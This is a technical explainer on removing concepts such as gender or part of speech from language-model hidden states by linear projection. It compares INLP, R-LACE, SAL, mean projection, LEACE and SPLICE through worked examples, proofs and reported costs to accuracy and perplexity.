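# Removing concepts from language models by linear projection, and what it costs in fluency and performance

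## What it means to remove a concept from a language model

Concept removal, or concept erasure, is a family of techniques for deleting information about a concept from the internal vectors of a language model. A concept is any labelled property of a text, such as the gender of the person in a biography, the part of speech of a word or the toxicity of a comment. One of the simplest techniques is linear projection, which removes the components of the vectors that lie along the directions carrying the concept. It doesn't require retraining the model, and its effects can be proved mathematically. It also deletes any other information carried along those directions, so the model may classify or write worse afterwards.

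### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Most current models do this with an architecture called the transformer, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present its computation as a running sum. The model starts with a vector for each token, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vector. In each layer an attention block gathers information from other tokens and adds it in, and a feed-forward block transforms the result and adds its own output:

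h(layer) = h(previous layer) + attention output + feed-forward output

The vector h is the token's hidden state at that layer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

Each layer adds to the hidden state it receives from the layer before, so editing a hidden state affects every later layer and the final prediction. A later layer may also recompute the deleted concept from the information that remains. Much of the research on concept removal uses BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks in a sentence instead of continuing it. BERT has the same kind of hidden states.

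### Reading a concept with a probe

Researchers test whether hidden states carry a concept by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the hidden state alone. For each possible value of the concept, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, using learned weights, and adds a constant. It then picks the value with the highest total. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) use sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the missing verb must agree with "boy". They train probes on BERT's hidden state at the blank to predict whether the subject is singular or plural.

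A probe's accuracy is informative only when compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues report that a linear probe on BERT predicts a word's coarse part of speech with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for always guessing the most common tag. Their probe for named entities (people, places, organisations) has a slightly higher accuracy of 93.5%, but a constant guess already achieves 86.1% on that task.

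*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) defines a concept as linearly guarded when no linear classifier can predict it from the model's hidden states more accurately than by always guessing the most common label. Linear erasure means editing the hidden states to meet this condition. A nonlinear classifier might still predict the concept afterward.

### Why concepts might be directions

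The best-known reason to expect weighted sums to find something as abstract as gender comes from word vectors. In 2013, researchers noticed that "king" minus "queen" gives roughly the same vector as "man" minus "woman", so one direction seemed to stand for gender whatever the word. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this finding. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives one formal version, in which a hidden state is a sum, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept present. If this were exactly right and the vectors did not overlap, subtracting a concept's vector would remove that concept and leave the others unchanged.

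The evidence only partly supports the formula. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75% of one collection of analogies like "man is to king as woman is to queen", but fewer than 30% of a larger one. They also list concepts that are not represented as a single direction, such as the days of the week, which GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle. A projection can still remove the circle, but it has to delete two directions because a circle lies in a plane.

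The choice of labels for a concept also matters. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for distinguishing black pieces from white ones scored between 62% and 75%, while probes for distinguishing the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99%. A projection fitted to the labels "black" and "white" would presumably have removed the wrong thing. The survey recommends limiting any claim of linearity to one model, one layer, one concept and one dataset, and the same caution applies to claims about removal.

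Sparse autoencoders can also find directions, without using labels. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large set. Researchers call these vectors "features" and infer what each one represents from the texts that activate it. One feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers raised its activation, the model's output shifted towards the topic of the bridge.

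### A projection in numbers

Take a hidden state with only two numbers, (3, 1), and suppose that gender lies along the direction (1, 0), with positive values for male and negative values for female. The component of the hidden state along that direction is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3. Subtracting it gives

(3, 1) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 1).

A second hidden state, (−3, 1), also becomes (0, 1). The two states differed only in gender, so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can now tell them apart. Applying the projection again changes nothing. The directions that a projection deletes form its kernel (here the horizontal axis), and its outputs form its range (here the vertical axis).

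The hidden state (5, 1) also ends up at (0, 1). If the difference between 3 and 5 encoded something other than gender, such as how formal the text was, the projection deletes that too. Real hidden states have far more dimensions, and the methods differ in how they choose the kernel and the range. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains one probe after another and deletes the directions each one uses, while least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) computes a single projection from the statistics of the hidden states and labels.

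### Reasons for removal, and the alternatives

Ravfogel and colleagues give fairness as their main reason for removing concepts. An employer or a bank may not want a classifier to consider an applicant's race, gender or age, even though the vectors it uses contain clues to all of these. Removal can also improve performance when the concept interferes with the task. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) applies the same technique to summaries of Swiss court cases in German, French and Italian. Erasing information about language from the vectors made a search that started from a summary in one language more likely to find the matching summary in another, except in one instance where the search was already perfect.

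Another reason to remove a concept is to find out whether the model relies on it. A probe can't show this, because a hidden state may contain information that later layers don't use. Elazar and colleagues therefore delete the concept and measure how the model's predictions change, a procedure they call amnesic probing. A fall in accuracy, which the bank would want to avoid, is for them evidence that the model was using the concept.

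The remaining purpose is to suppress unwanted output, such as toxic language, and here projection has plenty of competition:

- Prompting puts an instruction into the model's input.
- Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of the desired behaviour.
- Steering edits hidden states while the model runs, most often by adding a vector that pushes the output towards or away from a concept.
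- Switching off a sparse autoencoder feature means setting its activation to zero.
- Unlearning changes the weights so that the model no longer shows some body of knowledge. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), whose example is Harry Potter, sets the goal at chance-level accuracy on questions about the concept, with other knowledge intact.

### Measuring the cost

When the vectors feed a classifier, the natural measure is task accuracy, the share of correct answers on a task such as identifying a person's profession from a biography. For a model that predicts text, researchers usually measure how much probability it assigned to the words that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as someone guessing the roll of a fair eight-sided die.

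Perplexity per token is hard to compare across models because different models cut the same text into different tokens. Bits per byte avoids this problem by dividing the total loss, in bits, by the length of the text in bytes. Suppose a model gives a six-byte token a probability of 1/8. The loss is 3 bits, or 0.5 bits per byte, and the perplexity is 8. If an edit to the model lowers the probability to 1/64, the loss rises to 1 bit per byte and the perplexity to 64. Doubling the bits per byte squares the perplexity, so a small difference in bits per byte can mean a large difference in perplexity. *LEACE* (2023) reports 0.69 bits per byte for an unedited LLaMA 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, and 2.90 for a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

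These measures score the model on text that someone else wrote. To rate fluency, people or a second model score how natural the model's own text reads. Perplexity and rated fluency do not always change together.

### Needing the concept, or damage to something else

If a projection deletes part of speech and the model's predictions get worse, a single accuracy figure can't distinguish between two possible causes. The model may have needed part of speech, since a model that cannot tell whether a noun or a verb should come next will guess badly. In that case, even a projection that removed nothing else would make predictions worse. Or the projection may have disturbed other information that the model was using. This is collateral damage, and a better projection might avoid it.

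Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, use two-dimensional vectors, with one coordinate for gender and one for profession, to show how the damage can arise. When the two are correlated in the training data, a probe for gender tends to use profession too, so its direction mixes them. If that direction is (1, 1) instead of (1, 0), projecting it out sends (3, 1) to (1, −1) and (−3, 1) to (−2, 2). Both people had the same profession, coded as 1, but the first person's profession coordinate is now negative. Gender information also remains, because the two vectors still differ in the first coordinate. A profession classifier that never used gender would start making mistakes, and an observer might wrongly conclude that it had relied on gender.

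Elazar and colleagues introduced two controls to separate the explanations. They delete the same number of directions at random, to measure the harm from deletion itself. They also give the edited model the correct labels and retrain its final step, to see whether the concept alone accounts for the loss. Deleting coarse part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy in predicting words it could see in the input from 94.1% to 61.9%. Random deletion lowered it only to 89.7%. Restoring the part-of-speech labels raised accuracy to 97.3%, which is above the original, so this control is generous: the model gains from the correct labels and the extra training. For dependency labels, which mark each word's grammatical relation to another, the same help brought accuracy back only to 73.8%, so the deletion had removed something besides those labels. Deleting the start of a phrase did not lower accuracy at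 all, even though a probe could detect it well above the constant guess.

A later replication shows how much the result depends on the method. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) used INLP to remove dependency labels from BERT. This took 779 projections and lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 8.7%. The same number of random projections lowered it to 4.7%, so the experiment gave no evidence that BERT needed the labels. They then used mean projection, which deletes one direction for each of the 41 labels, and accuracy fell only to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for random deletion. A probe for the labels scored 14.3% on the edited hidden states, slightly above the 11.4% from always guessing the same label, so the removal was nearly complete. Most of the drop under INLP must therefore have come from damage to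 information other than the labels.

Even if removing a concept harms a model much more than deleting random directions does, that does not prove the model needs the concept. Random directions in a large space mostly miss what matters, whereas a targeted projection removes directions along which the hidden states differ a good deal, and those are likely to carry other useful information too. It helps to compare two methods that remove the same concept, as *LEACE* does by erasing part of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B. The loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older projection method, spectral attribute removal. Both methods erase the concept linearly, so the model's need for it cannot easily explain the gap between them. The rise to 1.73 is better read as an upper limit on the damage from losing linearly readable part of speech in this set-up, since LEACE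 may do some damage of its own.

Canby and colleagues look for damage directly in the hidden states. They train separate probes on data not used to make the edit, and measure completeness, which is how thoroughly the edit changed the target concept, and selectivity, which is how little it changed other concepts. In the sentence about the boy and the keys, a selective edit to the number of "boy" leaves the number of "keys" readable. On BERT, they tested two removal methods, INLP and a relative of it called RLACE, and several methods that replace the concept's value with a different one. None achieved both full completeness and full selectivity. This measure of selectivity covers only concepts for which somebody has labels and a probe. Damage to anything else will show up, if at all, in the model's predictions.

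## How the projections are computed

The damage a projection does depends on both its kernel (what it deletes) and its range (where its outputs lie). The earliest researchers chose the kernel largely by intuition. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the vectors of paired words such as "she" and "he", and deleted the main directions of those differences. But when Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, deleted up to ten such directions from GloVe word vectors, a probe could still tell male-associated words from female-associated ones about as well as before. Later methods learn their directions from labelled data.

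We can compare the projections by hand on a small example. Suppose that each hidden state has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which both average zero over the dataset. The variance (average squared distance from the mean) is 4 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so the total variance is 5. Their covariance is zero, meaning that neither tends to rise or fall with the other. Half of the texts are about men and half are about women, and the hidden states average (0.5, 0.5) for the texts about men and (−0.5, −0.5) for those about women.

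### INLP: train a probe, delete its direction, repeat

Iterative nullspace projection starts from a trained probe. For a concept with two values, the probe has a single weight vector w and scores a hidden state x by the weighted sum w·x. The hidden states for which this sum is zero make up the probe's null space. INLP moves every hidden state to the nearest point of the null space:

x − (w·x / w·w) w

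The old probe now gives every hidden state the same score. A new probe, trained on the projected states, can usually still predict the concept from another direction, so INLP removes that direction too and repeats this until no new probe predicts better than a constant guess. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that each probe's direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, and that the whole sequence is equivalent to one projection onto the states that every probe scores as zero. Each round removes at most one dimension for a two-valued concept, while a probe for k classes has k weight vectors and can remove up to k dimensions a round.

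They tested the method on GloVe vectors for 7,500 male-associated words, 7,500 female-associated words and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear probe at first separated the two genders perfectly, but after 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%. For their fairness experiments, they trained the probe in each round on the biographies of a single profession, chosen at random. They made this change because a linear probe can fail to detect a concept across a whole dataset but still detect it within part of the data. For example, it might not detect gender across all biographies but still detect it among those of nurses.

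Thirty-five rounds is a lot for a distinction with two values, and the two-feature example shows why INLP can need more than one. Suppose the probe is a least-squares regression that predicts +1 for men and −1 for women. Each feature has a covariance of 0.5 with this label. The regression divides each covariance by the feature's variance, which gives weights of 0.125 and 0.5, in the direction (1, 4). The second feature gets more weight because it is less noisy. Deleting (1, 4) moves the men's mean from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.35, −0.09), and the women's mean to the opposite point. The means still differ, so a second probe can predict gender, and deleting its direction as well leaves only the zero vector. INLP has removed both dimensions, although deleting only (1, 1) would have made the two means equal.

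### R-LACE: a game between a projection and a probe

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues proved that INLP can delete more directions than necessary whenever the probe is a least-squares regression. The direction that a probe finds most useful is generally not the direction whose loss hurts the next probe most. Their alternative, relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (R-LACE), looks for the second kind of direction from the start. It fits a probe with weights θ and an orthogonal projection R at the same time, with opposite aims:

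minimise over θ, maximise over R: the sum over all examples of loss(y, θ·Rx)

Here y is the label, and R may delete k directions, where the user sets k in advance. Training adjusts the probe to lower the prediction loss and the projection to raise it. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues advise using the smallest k that pushes the loss to its maximum, since deleting each extra direction also removes other information.

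For least-squares regression, the game has an exact solution. The projection deletes one direction, the vector of covariances between the features and the label. After that, the best prediction is the label's average, and the remaining loss equals the label's variance. In the two-feature example, the covariances are (0.5, 0.5), so the projection deletes only the direction (1, 1).

For classifiers there is no such formula, and a search by small steps runs into a difficulty. The average of two projection matrices is usually not a projection matrix, so a straight line from one to another leaves the set of projections, and minimax games over such a set are hard to solve. R-LACE therefore searches a larger set that fills in the gaps, the Fantope, which consists of symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. Training repeats three steps:

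1. Adjust the probe to lower the loss.
2. Adjust the matrix to raise the loss.
3. Move the matrix back to the nearest point in the Fantope.

In the GloVe experiment the final matrix was close to a true projection.

R-LACE needed to delete only one direction. On GloVe vectors, this lowered a gender probe's accuracy to almost 50%, a level INLP had not reached after deleting 20 directions. On BERT's vectors for short biographies, deleting one R-LACE direction lowered the probe's accuracy from 99.3% to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender. Deleting one INLP direction left it at 99.0%, and INLP needed about 100 directions to achieve a similar effect. The INLP paper had concluded that gender occupies dozens or even hundreds of directions, but most of those now seem to have been a product of the method. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) starts from the same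 game, with one deleted direction, and extends it to nonlinear probes.

### SAL and mean projection: no probe at all

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced spectral attribute removal (SAL), which, unlike INLP and R-LACE, doesn't require training classifiers. SAL starts with the cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ between hidden states and class labels. Each text's label is a list with a 1 in the position for its class and 0 elsewhere. The matrix has one row for each number in the hidden state and one column for each class, and each entry is the covariance between that number and the label's value for that class.

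Singular value decomposition then breaks the table down into pairs of directions, one among the hidden states and one among the labels. The first pair has the largest covariance of any pair, the second has the largest among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. Each pair's singular value gives the size of its covariance. SAL deletes the first k hidden-state directions, which are the ones that vary most with the label. Principal component analysis uses similar algebra but keeps the directions in which the data vary most. To choose k, Shao and colleagues look for a sharp drop in the singular values, taking the first k for which the largest singular value exceeds the (k+1)th by more than a chosen factor.

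In their GloVe experiment, deleting one direction did not affect a linear gender probe, but deleting two reduced its accuracy to 50.2%. With two classes, though, a properly computed cross-covariance matrix has only one non-zero singular value, so there should have been no second direction to delete. A possible explanation is that the computation subtracted the averages from neither the vectors nor the labels. The first direction would then mostly reflect the word vectors' shared average, and the second would reflect gender.

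*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposed a still simpler method, mean projection. For two classes, it subtracts one class's average hidden state from the other's and deletes the direction of the difference. For n classes, it needs n − 1 differences. In the two-feature example, the difference is (1, 1).

Mean projection was designed to address a weakness in the support vector machine, a type of probe that INLP often uses. This classifier places its boundary to leave the widest gap between the classes, so the boundary depends only on the points at the edges of the classes. If most of a class sits far from the edge, deleting the direction perpendicular to the boundary can leave most of the two classes separated. Mean projection instead uses the average of each class, which takes every point into account. In the gender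 experiments of Haghighatkhah and colleagues, one mean projection did what took INLP 10 to 15 rounds.

For two classes, mean projection and SAL are the same method. If a share p of the texts belongs to class 1, the covariance between the hidden state and a 0/1 label is

p(1 − p) × (mean of class 1 − mean of class 0),

which points along the difference of the means. It is also the direction that R-LACE deletes in the regression case. Three groups had arrived at one answer, from a game, a matrix decomposition and a pair of averages.

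### The linear guardedness theorem

*LEACE* gave the reason in 2023. Its main theorem concerns linear predictors, such as probes, and convex losses. A linear predictor has the form b + Ax, where x is a hidden state, the matrix A holds the weights and b holds the constants. A loss is convex if the loss of an average of several predictions is never higher than the average of their separate losses. Squared error is an example. If the right answer is 1, the predictions 0 and 2 each have an error of 1, while their average has an error of 0. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers and language models, is also convex.

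*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) defines a concept as guarded if access to the hidden state lowers the best achievable cross-entropy for predicting it by less than some tolerance ε. *LEACE* uses a stricter definition, in which a concept is linearly guarded if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor does better than the best constant prediction.

The theorem says that, for labels that sort texts into classes, the following conditions are equivalent:

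- The concept is linearly guarded.
- Every class has the same mean hidden state.
- Every number in the hidden state has zero covariance with every column of the labels.

The proof that equal means are sufficient takes a few lines. Take any linear predictor and consider the texts in one class, i. Jensen's inequality is the general form of the averaging property above, and it gives

average loss in class i ≥ loss of the average prediction in class i.

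Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction for the class equals its prediction for the class's mean hidden state, b + A·E[X | class i], where E stands for an average. By assumption that mean is the same as the overall mean, E[X]. So

average loss in class i ≥ loss of predicting b + A·E[X] for a text in class i.

The prediction on the right no longer depends on the text or the class, so it is constant. Averaging over the classes shows that, for any linear predictor, some constant prediction has a loss at least as low, which is what guardedness requires.

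In the other direction, suppose that the best constant prediction cannot be improved on under cross-entropy. That constant gives each class a probability equal to its share of the data, pᵢ. If one now lets the weights for class i move away from zero, the loss changes at a rate of

pᵢ × (E[X] − E[X | class i]).

If this were not zero, a small step in the right direction would lower the loss, which contradicts the assumption, so every class mean must equal the overall mean. The third condition follows because the covariance between the hidden state and the column for class i is pᵢ × (E[X | class i] − E[X]).

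The theorem reconciles two claims about mean projection. *LEACE* states that it always guarantees linear guardedness, while Haghighatkhah and colleagues warn that it may leave the classes easy to separate if a few outliers drag a class average away from the bulk of the class. Both are correct, because the first claim is about convex losses and the second is about accuracy. Suppose that after a projection one class has the values −1, −1, −1 and 3, and the other has 1, 1, 1 and −3. Both average zero, so a probe trained to minimise cross-entropy would learn nothing from them, but a rule that checks whether the value is negative would be right 75% of the time. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also offer a variant that replaces the average with the Tukey median, a central point that outliers barely move. They prove that this variant makes the number of errors after one projection nearly as large as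 possible in the worst case, but they recommend the ordinary average in practice because the Tukey median is very slow to compute in hundreds of dimensions.

### Which directions have to go

The theorem also settles which directions a projection must delete. Suppose that the edit has the form r(x) = Rx + b. The constant b has no effect on covariances, and multiplying by R turns the cross-covariance matrix into RΣ_XZ. The edited states are therefore linearly guarded exactly when

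RΣ_XZ = 0,

in other words, when R deletes every column of the cross-covariance matrix. With k classes, these columns span at most k − 1 dimensions. When *LEACE* erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, the edit cost 17 dimensions. The same condition confirms that SAL guards the concept provided that it deletes all the directions with non-zero singular values.

The result also holds for concepts measured on a scale, such as a sentiment score, if the probe is a least-squares regression. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) treats an entire second embedding as the concept. If the concept has as many coordinates as the hidden state and the cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ is invertible, only R = 0 satisfies RΣ_XZ = 0, so the edit turns every hidden state into the same vector. This happens even when the original covariances are tiny, because the condition requires the covariances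 after the edit to be exactly zero.

### Deriving LEACE

Many matrices satisfy the condition, and R = 0 always does. Least-squares concept erasure uses the one that changes the hidden states least, measured by the mean squared distance between x and r(x).

Adding the same constant b to every edited state cannot help guard the concept, so b should keep the overall mean unchanged. We can then assume for the rest of the derivation that the hidden states average zero.

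The main step is a change of coordinates called whitening. Let Σ_XX be the covariance matrix of the hidden states x, and let W be the inverse of its square root. The whitened states u = Wx have variance 1 in every direction, and their coordinates are uncorrelated. Multiplying by W⁺, the inverse of W, recovers the original states, x = W⁺u. If the hidden states do not vary in some direction, W⁺ is a pseudoinverse, which ignores that direction. *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory* (2026), which uses LEACE to find the directions that encode timing in a speech model, explains that whitening reduces the influence of the features' correlations and raw scales.

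In these coordinates the problem becomes simple. Write the edited state as Bu for some unknown matrix B. The edit changes the hidden state by

Bu − W⁺u = (B − W⁺)u.

Since the coordinates of u are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the mean squared change is just the sum of the squared entries of B − W⁺. The guarding condition becomes B(WΣ_XZ) = 0, which means that every row of B must be at right angles to every column of WΣ_XZ. The task is now to find the matrix nearest to W⁺ whose rows satisfy that requirement, and the solution is to project each row of W⁺ orthogonally:

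B = W⁺(I − P),

where I is the identity matrix and P is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_XZ. Translating back to the original coordinates and restoring the mean gives the LEACE formula:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the mean, whitens, picks out the part that covaries with the concept, unwhitens that part, and subtracts it from the original hidden state. Each row of the matrix B can be solved for separately, so giving some coordinates more weight in the measure of distance doesn't change the solution. *LEACE* shows that the same formula minimises the mean squared change for every such weighting.

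Fitting the formula requires only the means and covariances, which a program can update as it reads the data. In the experiment on gender in BERT, LEACE ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE. Only the fitting step uses labels, so the finished edit works on unlabelled text.

*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for methods that explain a model's predictions through concepts, calls LEACE the state-of-the-art erasure method but applies it only to a disease-detection dataset, where a label of 0 means that a symptom is absent. It considers erasure ill-defined for concepts such as gender, where no value stands for absence. The theorem doesn't require such a value, and LEACE erases gender as well as any other concept. The restriction still has a reason, because LEACE moves the means of all classes to the overall mean, which in the two-feature example lies halfway between men and women. The edited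 state of a biography therefore represents something like an average over genders, which may not match the state the model would have had for a text with no gender in it.

### Why the better projection is oblique

In the two-feature example, the covariance matrix is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so W is diagonal with entries 1/2 and 1. The cross-covariance (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.25, 0.5) after whitening, which points along (1, 2). Carrying out the multiplications gives two matrices to compare:

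- Orthogonal projection: [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]]
- LEACE: [[0.8, −0.8], [−0.2, 0.2]]

The orthogonal projection and LEACE both map (1, 1) to (0, 0), so they have the same kernel and both guard gender, but they map other states differently. The orthogonal projection maps (2, 1) to (0.5, −0.5), while LEACE maps it to (0.8, −0.2), which is closer to the original state. Over the whole dataset, the mean squared change is 2.5 for the orthogonal projection and 1.6 for LEACE. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) divides the squared change by the total variance so that edits to different models can be compared. On that scale, the change is 50% for the orthogonal projection and 32% for LEACE.

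The gap has a simple source. Any projection that deletes (1, 1) subtracts the same amount from both features, and that amount is a weighted sum, ax₁ + bx₂. The weights must add up to 1, or the class means would not end up at zero. The mean squared change is then

2 × (4a² + b²).

The orthogonal projection uses equal weights, a = b = 0.5, which gives 2.5. The first feature varies more, so giving it half the weight makes the subtracted amount vary more than necessary. LEACE uses a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, which minimize the expression at 1.6. Statisticians use the same rule, weighting by the inverse of the variance, to combine measurements of unequal precision.

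An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point of its range, which is why Ravfogel and colleagues described the projection in INLP as the least harmful one available. That argument holds if the range is fixed, but the theorem restricts only the kernel. The range can be chosen if the projection is allowed to be oblique, meaning that it moves points towards its range at a slant instead of at right angles. In the example, LEACE's range is the line through (4, −1), which runs close to the long axis of the data, so most points move less than they would under the orthogonal projection with the same kernel. INLP's first round projected the data onto the same line, but it moved the points along (1, 4), which left the class means apart, while LEACE moves them along (1, 1), which brings the means together.

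Another example, from an appendix to *LEACE*, shows how an oblique projection differs from an orthogonal one when features are correlated. The first feature is +1 or −1 at random, the label is independently +1 or −1, and the second feature is the sum of the first feature and the label. Only the second feature carries information about the label. The best orthogonal projection sets it to zero, a mean squared change of 2. The best oblique projection replaces it with a copy of the first feature, a mean squared change of 1. The copy contains no information about the label, but it restores the part of the second feature that was predictable from the first. A later layer that uses the second feature therefore receives a partial reconstruction instead of zero.

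The range can also be chosen for purposes other than keeping the average change small. SPLICE, introduced by Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, has the same kernel as LEACE, but its range is chosen to preserve information relevant to a given task.

Much of the remaining change LEACE makes to hidden states comes from editing each text without its label. If the label is available, a variant called Oracle LEACE subtracts the mean of the text's class from its hidden state and adds the overall mean. In the two-feature example, it subtracts (0.5, 0.5) for every text about a man and adds it for every text about a woman, for a mean squared change of only 0.5. The result is linearly guarded, although the edit is no longer a projection of the hidden state.

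Oblique projections also have the drawback that they can make a vector longer, which an orthogonal projection never does. In the example, LEACE turns (1, −1) into (1.6, −0.4), which is about 17% longer, while the orthogonal projection leaves it unchanged. When *LEACE* applied the edit at every layer of a model, hidden states at some layers grew until the output was no longer a valid number. SAL never caused this. The remedy was to blend the LEACE matrix with the SAL matrix whenever the edit would increase the total variance, using enough of the SAL matrix to bring the variance back to its original level. Since both matrices delete the columns of Σ_XZ, any blend of them does too, and the concept stays guarded.

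Mean projection, the simpler method, may be good enough for some purposes. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues erased BERT's dependency labels, it hid them from a probe exactly as well as LEACE did. They recommend starting with mean projection, which takes less compute, and adding LEACE when the control tests give reason for doubt.

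## Which losses follow from the mathematics

A projection can damage a task in two ways. It removes the information in its kernel, which no later training can recover from the edited states. The remaining information reaches the next layer as vectors in the projection's range, and a network that hasn't been retrained may respond badly to them. The mathematics settles most questions about the first kind of damage but far fewer about the second.

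The two-feature example needs a task to show both kinds of damage. Suppose half the texts are about professors, coded +1, and half are about other people, coded −1. The task covariance, which is this label's covariance with x₁ and x₂, is (1, 0). The gender covariance is still (0.5, 0.5).

Deleting the direction (1, 1) removes much more than gender. The hidden states have a variance of 2.5 along that direction, and the gap between the men's and women's means contributes only 0.5 of it. The projection also deletes the other 2.0, or 80%, which is variation within each gender.

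### SPLICE: a range chosen for the task

Holstege and colleagues start from the conjecture that the information useful for a task lies in the directions that covary with the task label. SPLICE therefore places two conditions on the projection matrix P, where Σ_XY is the cross-covariance between the hidden states and the task labels:

PΣ_XZ = 0 and PΣ_XY = Σ_XY

The kernel constraint, on the left, is the same guarding condition that LEACE satisfies. The range constraint, on the right, leaves the task covariance unchanged. Many matrices satisfy both, and SPLICE uses the one that changes the hidden states least in mean square. Fitting SPLICE requires task labels as well as concept labels. The method appears as SPLINCE in later papers, including *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) and *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026).

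The solution is

P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW

where W is the whitening matrix from the LEACE formula and ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The columns of U span all the directions at right angles to the whitened concept covariance. The columns of V span the chosen range, which contains the whitened task covariance and every direction at right angles to both covariances. Read from right to left, the formula whitens the hidden state, drops the concept's directions, moves what remains onto the chosen range and unwhitens the result.

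In the example, whitening turns the gender covariance towards (1, 2) and leaves the task covariance along (1, 0). U is then (2, −1) divided by its length, V is (1, 0), and the formula gives

[[1, −1], [0, 0]].

SPLICE therefore subtracts x₂ from both features, mapping (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ − x₂, 0). The mean squared change is 2.0, compared with 1.6 for LEACE and 2.5 for the orthogonal projection.

SPLICE reduces to LEACE when the concept and task covariances are perpendicular after whitening. Being perpendicular before whitening is not enough. For example, a task covariance of (1, −1) would be perpendicular to the concept covariance (1, 1), but SPLICE would give the orthogonal projection instead of LEACE. If the task covariance were (4, −1), SPLICE and LEACE would coincide, because (4, −1) already lies in LEACE's range.

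The constraints also conflict when the two covariances point in the same direction, since P cannot both delete a vector and preserve it. The theorem excludes that case, but when the directions are close, the edit can still be large. With a task covariance of (1, 0.8), SPLICE maps a hidden state to 5(x₁ − x₂) times (1, 0.8), and the mean squared change is 178, over 35 times the total variance of the data. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLICE prioritizes preserving the task covariance over keeping the edit small, and can distort the hidden states as a result.

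*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* points out that preserving only the length of the task covariance is generally a weaker constraint than preserving the vector itself. In the example, the projection that maps (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂ − x₁) also erases gender and keeps the task covariance at length 1, but it changes that covariance from (1, 0) to (0, −1). A later layer that reads the profession from the first feature would then always receive zero.

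### The refitting theorem

Write d for x₁ − x₂. The edited states are then:

- Orthogonal projection: (0.5d, −0.5d)
- LEACE: (0.8d, −0.2d)
- SPLICE: (d, 0)

All three keep only d, so a linear classifier trained on any of them just multiplies d by some number and adds a constant. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if two projections have the same kernel, a linear model refitted after either one makes the same predictions, provided its training loss has a unique minimum and no penalty on the weights.

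The proof uses the fact that the two projections, P_A and P_B, have the same kernel. Under either projection, two hidden states have the same image exactly when their difference lies in that kernel. Each output of P_A therefore corresponds to exactly one output of P_B, and the correspondence is linear and invertible. Any weights fitted to one set of outputs can be converted into weights that give identical scores on the other. The lowest achievable loss is therefore the same for both, and because the minimum is unique, the predictions are also the same.

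The translation also applies to nonlinear networks trained from scratch on the edited states. Each set of states determines the other, so both contain the same information, although a network might learn to extract it more easily from one of them.

A larger kernel can hurt performance even after refitting. In the example, INLP deleted both dimensions and turned every input into the zero vector, so a new classifier could do no better than a constant guess.

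Regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, breaks the equivalence. To produce the score d, a classifier needs weights whose squares sum to at least 2 after the orthogonal projection, 1.47 after LEACE and 1 after SPLICE. The same penalty therefore suppresses the task signal least after SPLICE. When Holstege and colleagues lowered the penalty strength to 0.0001 on a set of biographies, the differences between the methods became indistinguishable from zero, as the theorem predicts.

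### What a frozen network receives

A frozen network cannot adapt its weights to the new range. Suppose a layer computes x₁ + 4x₂, which gives 6 for the hidden state (2, 1). After the orthogonal projection it gives −1.5, after LEACE 0, and after SPLICE 1, even though the three edited vectors contain the same information.

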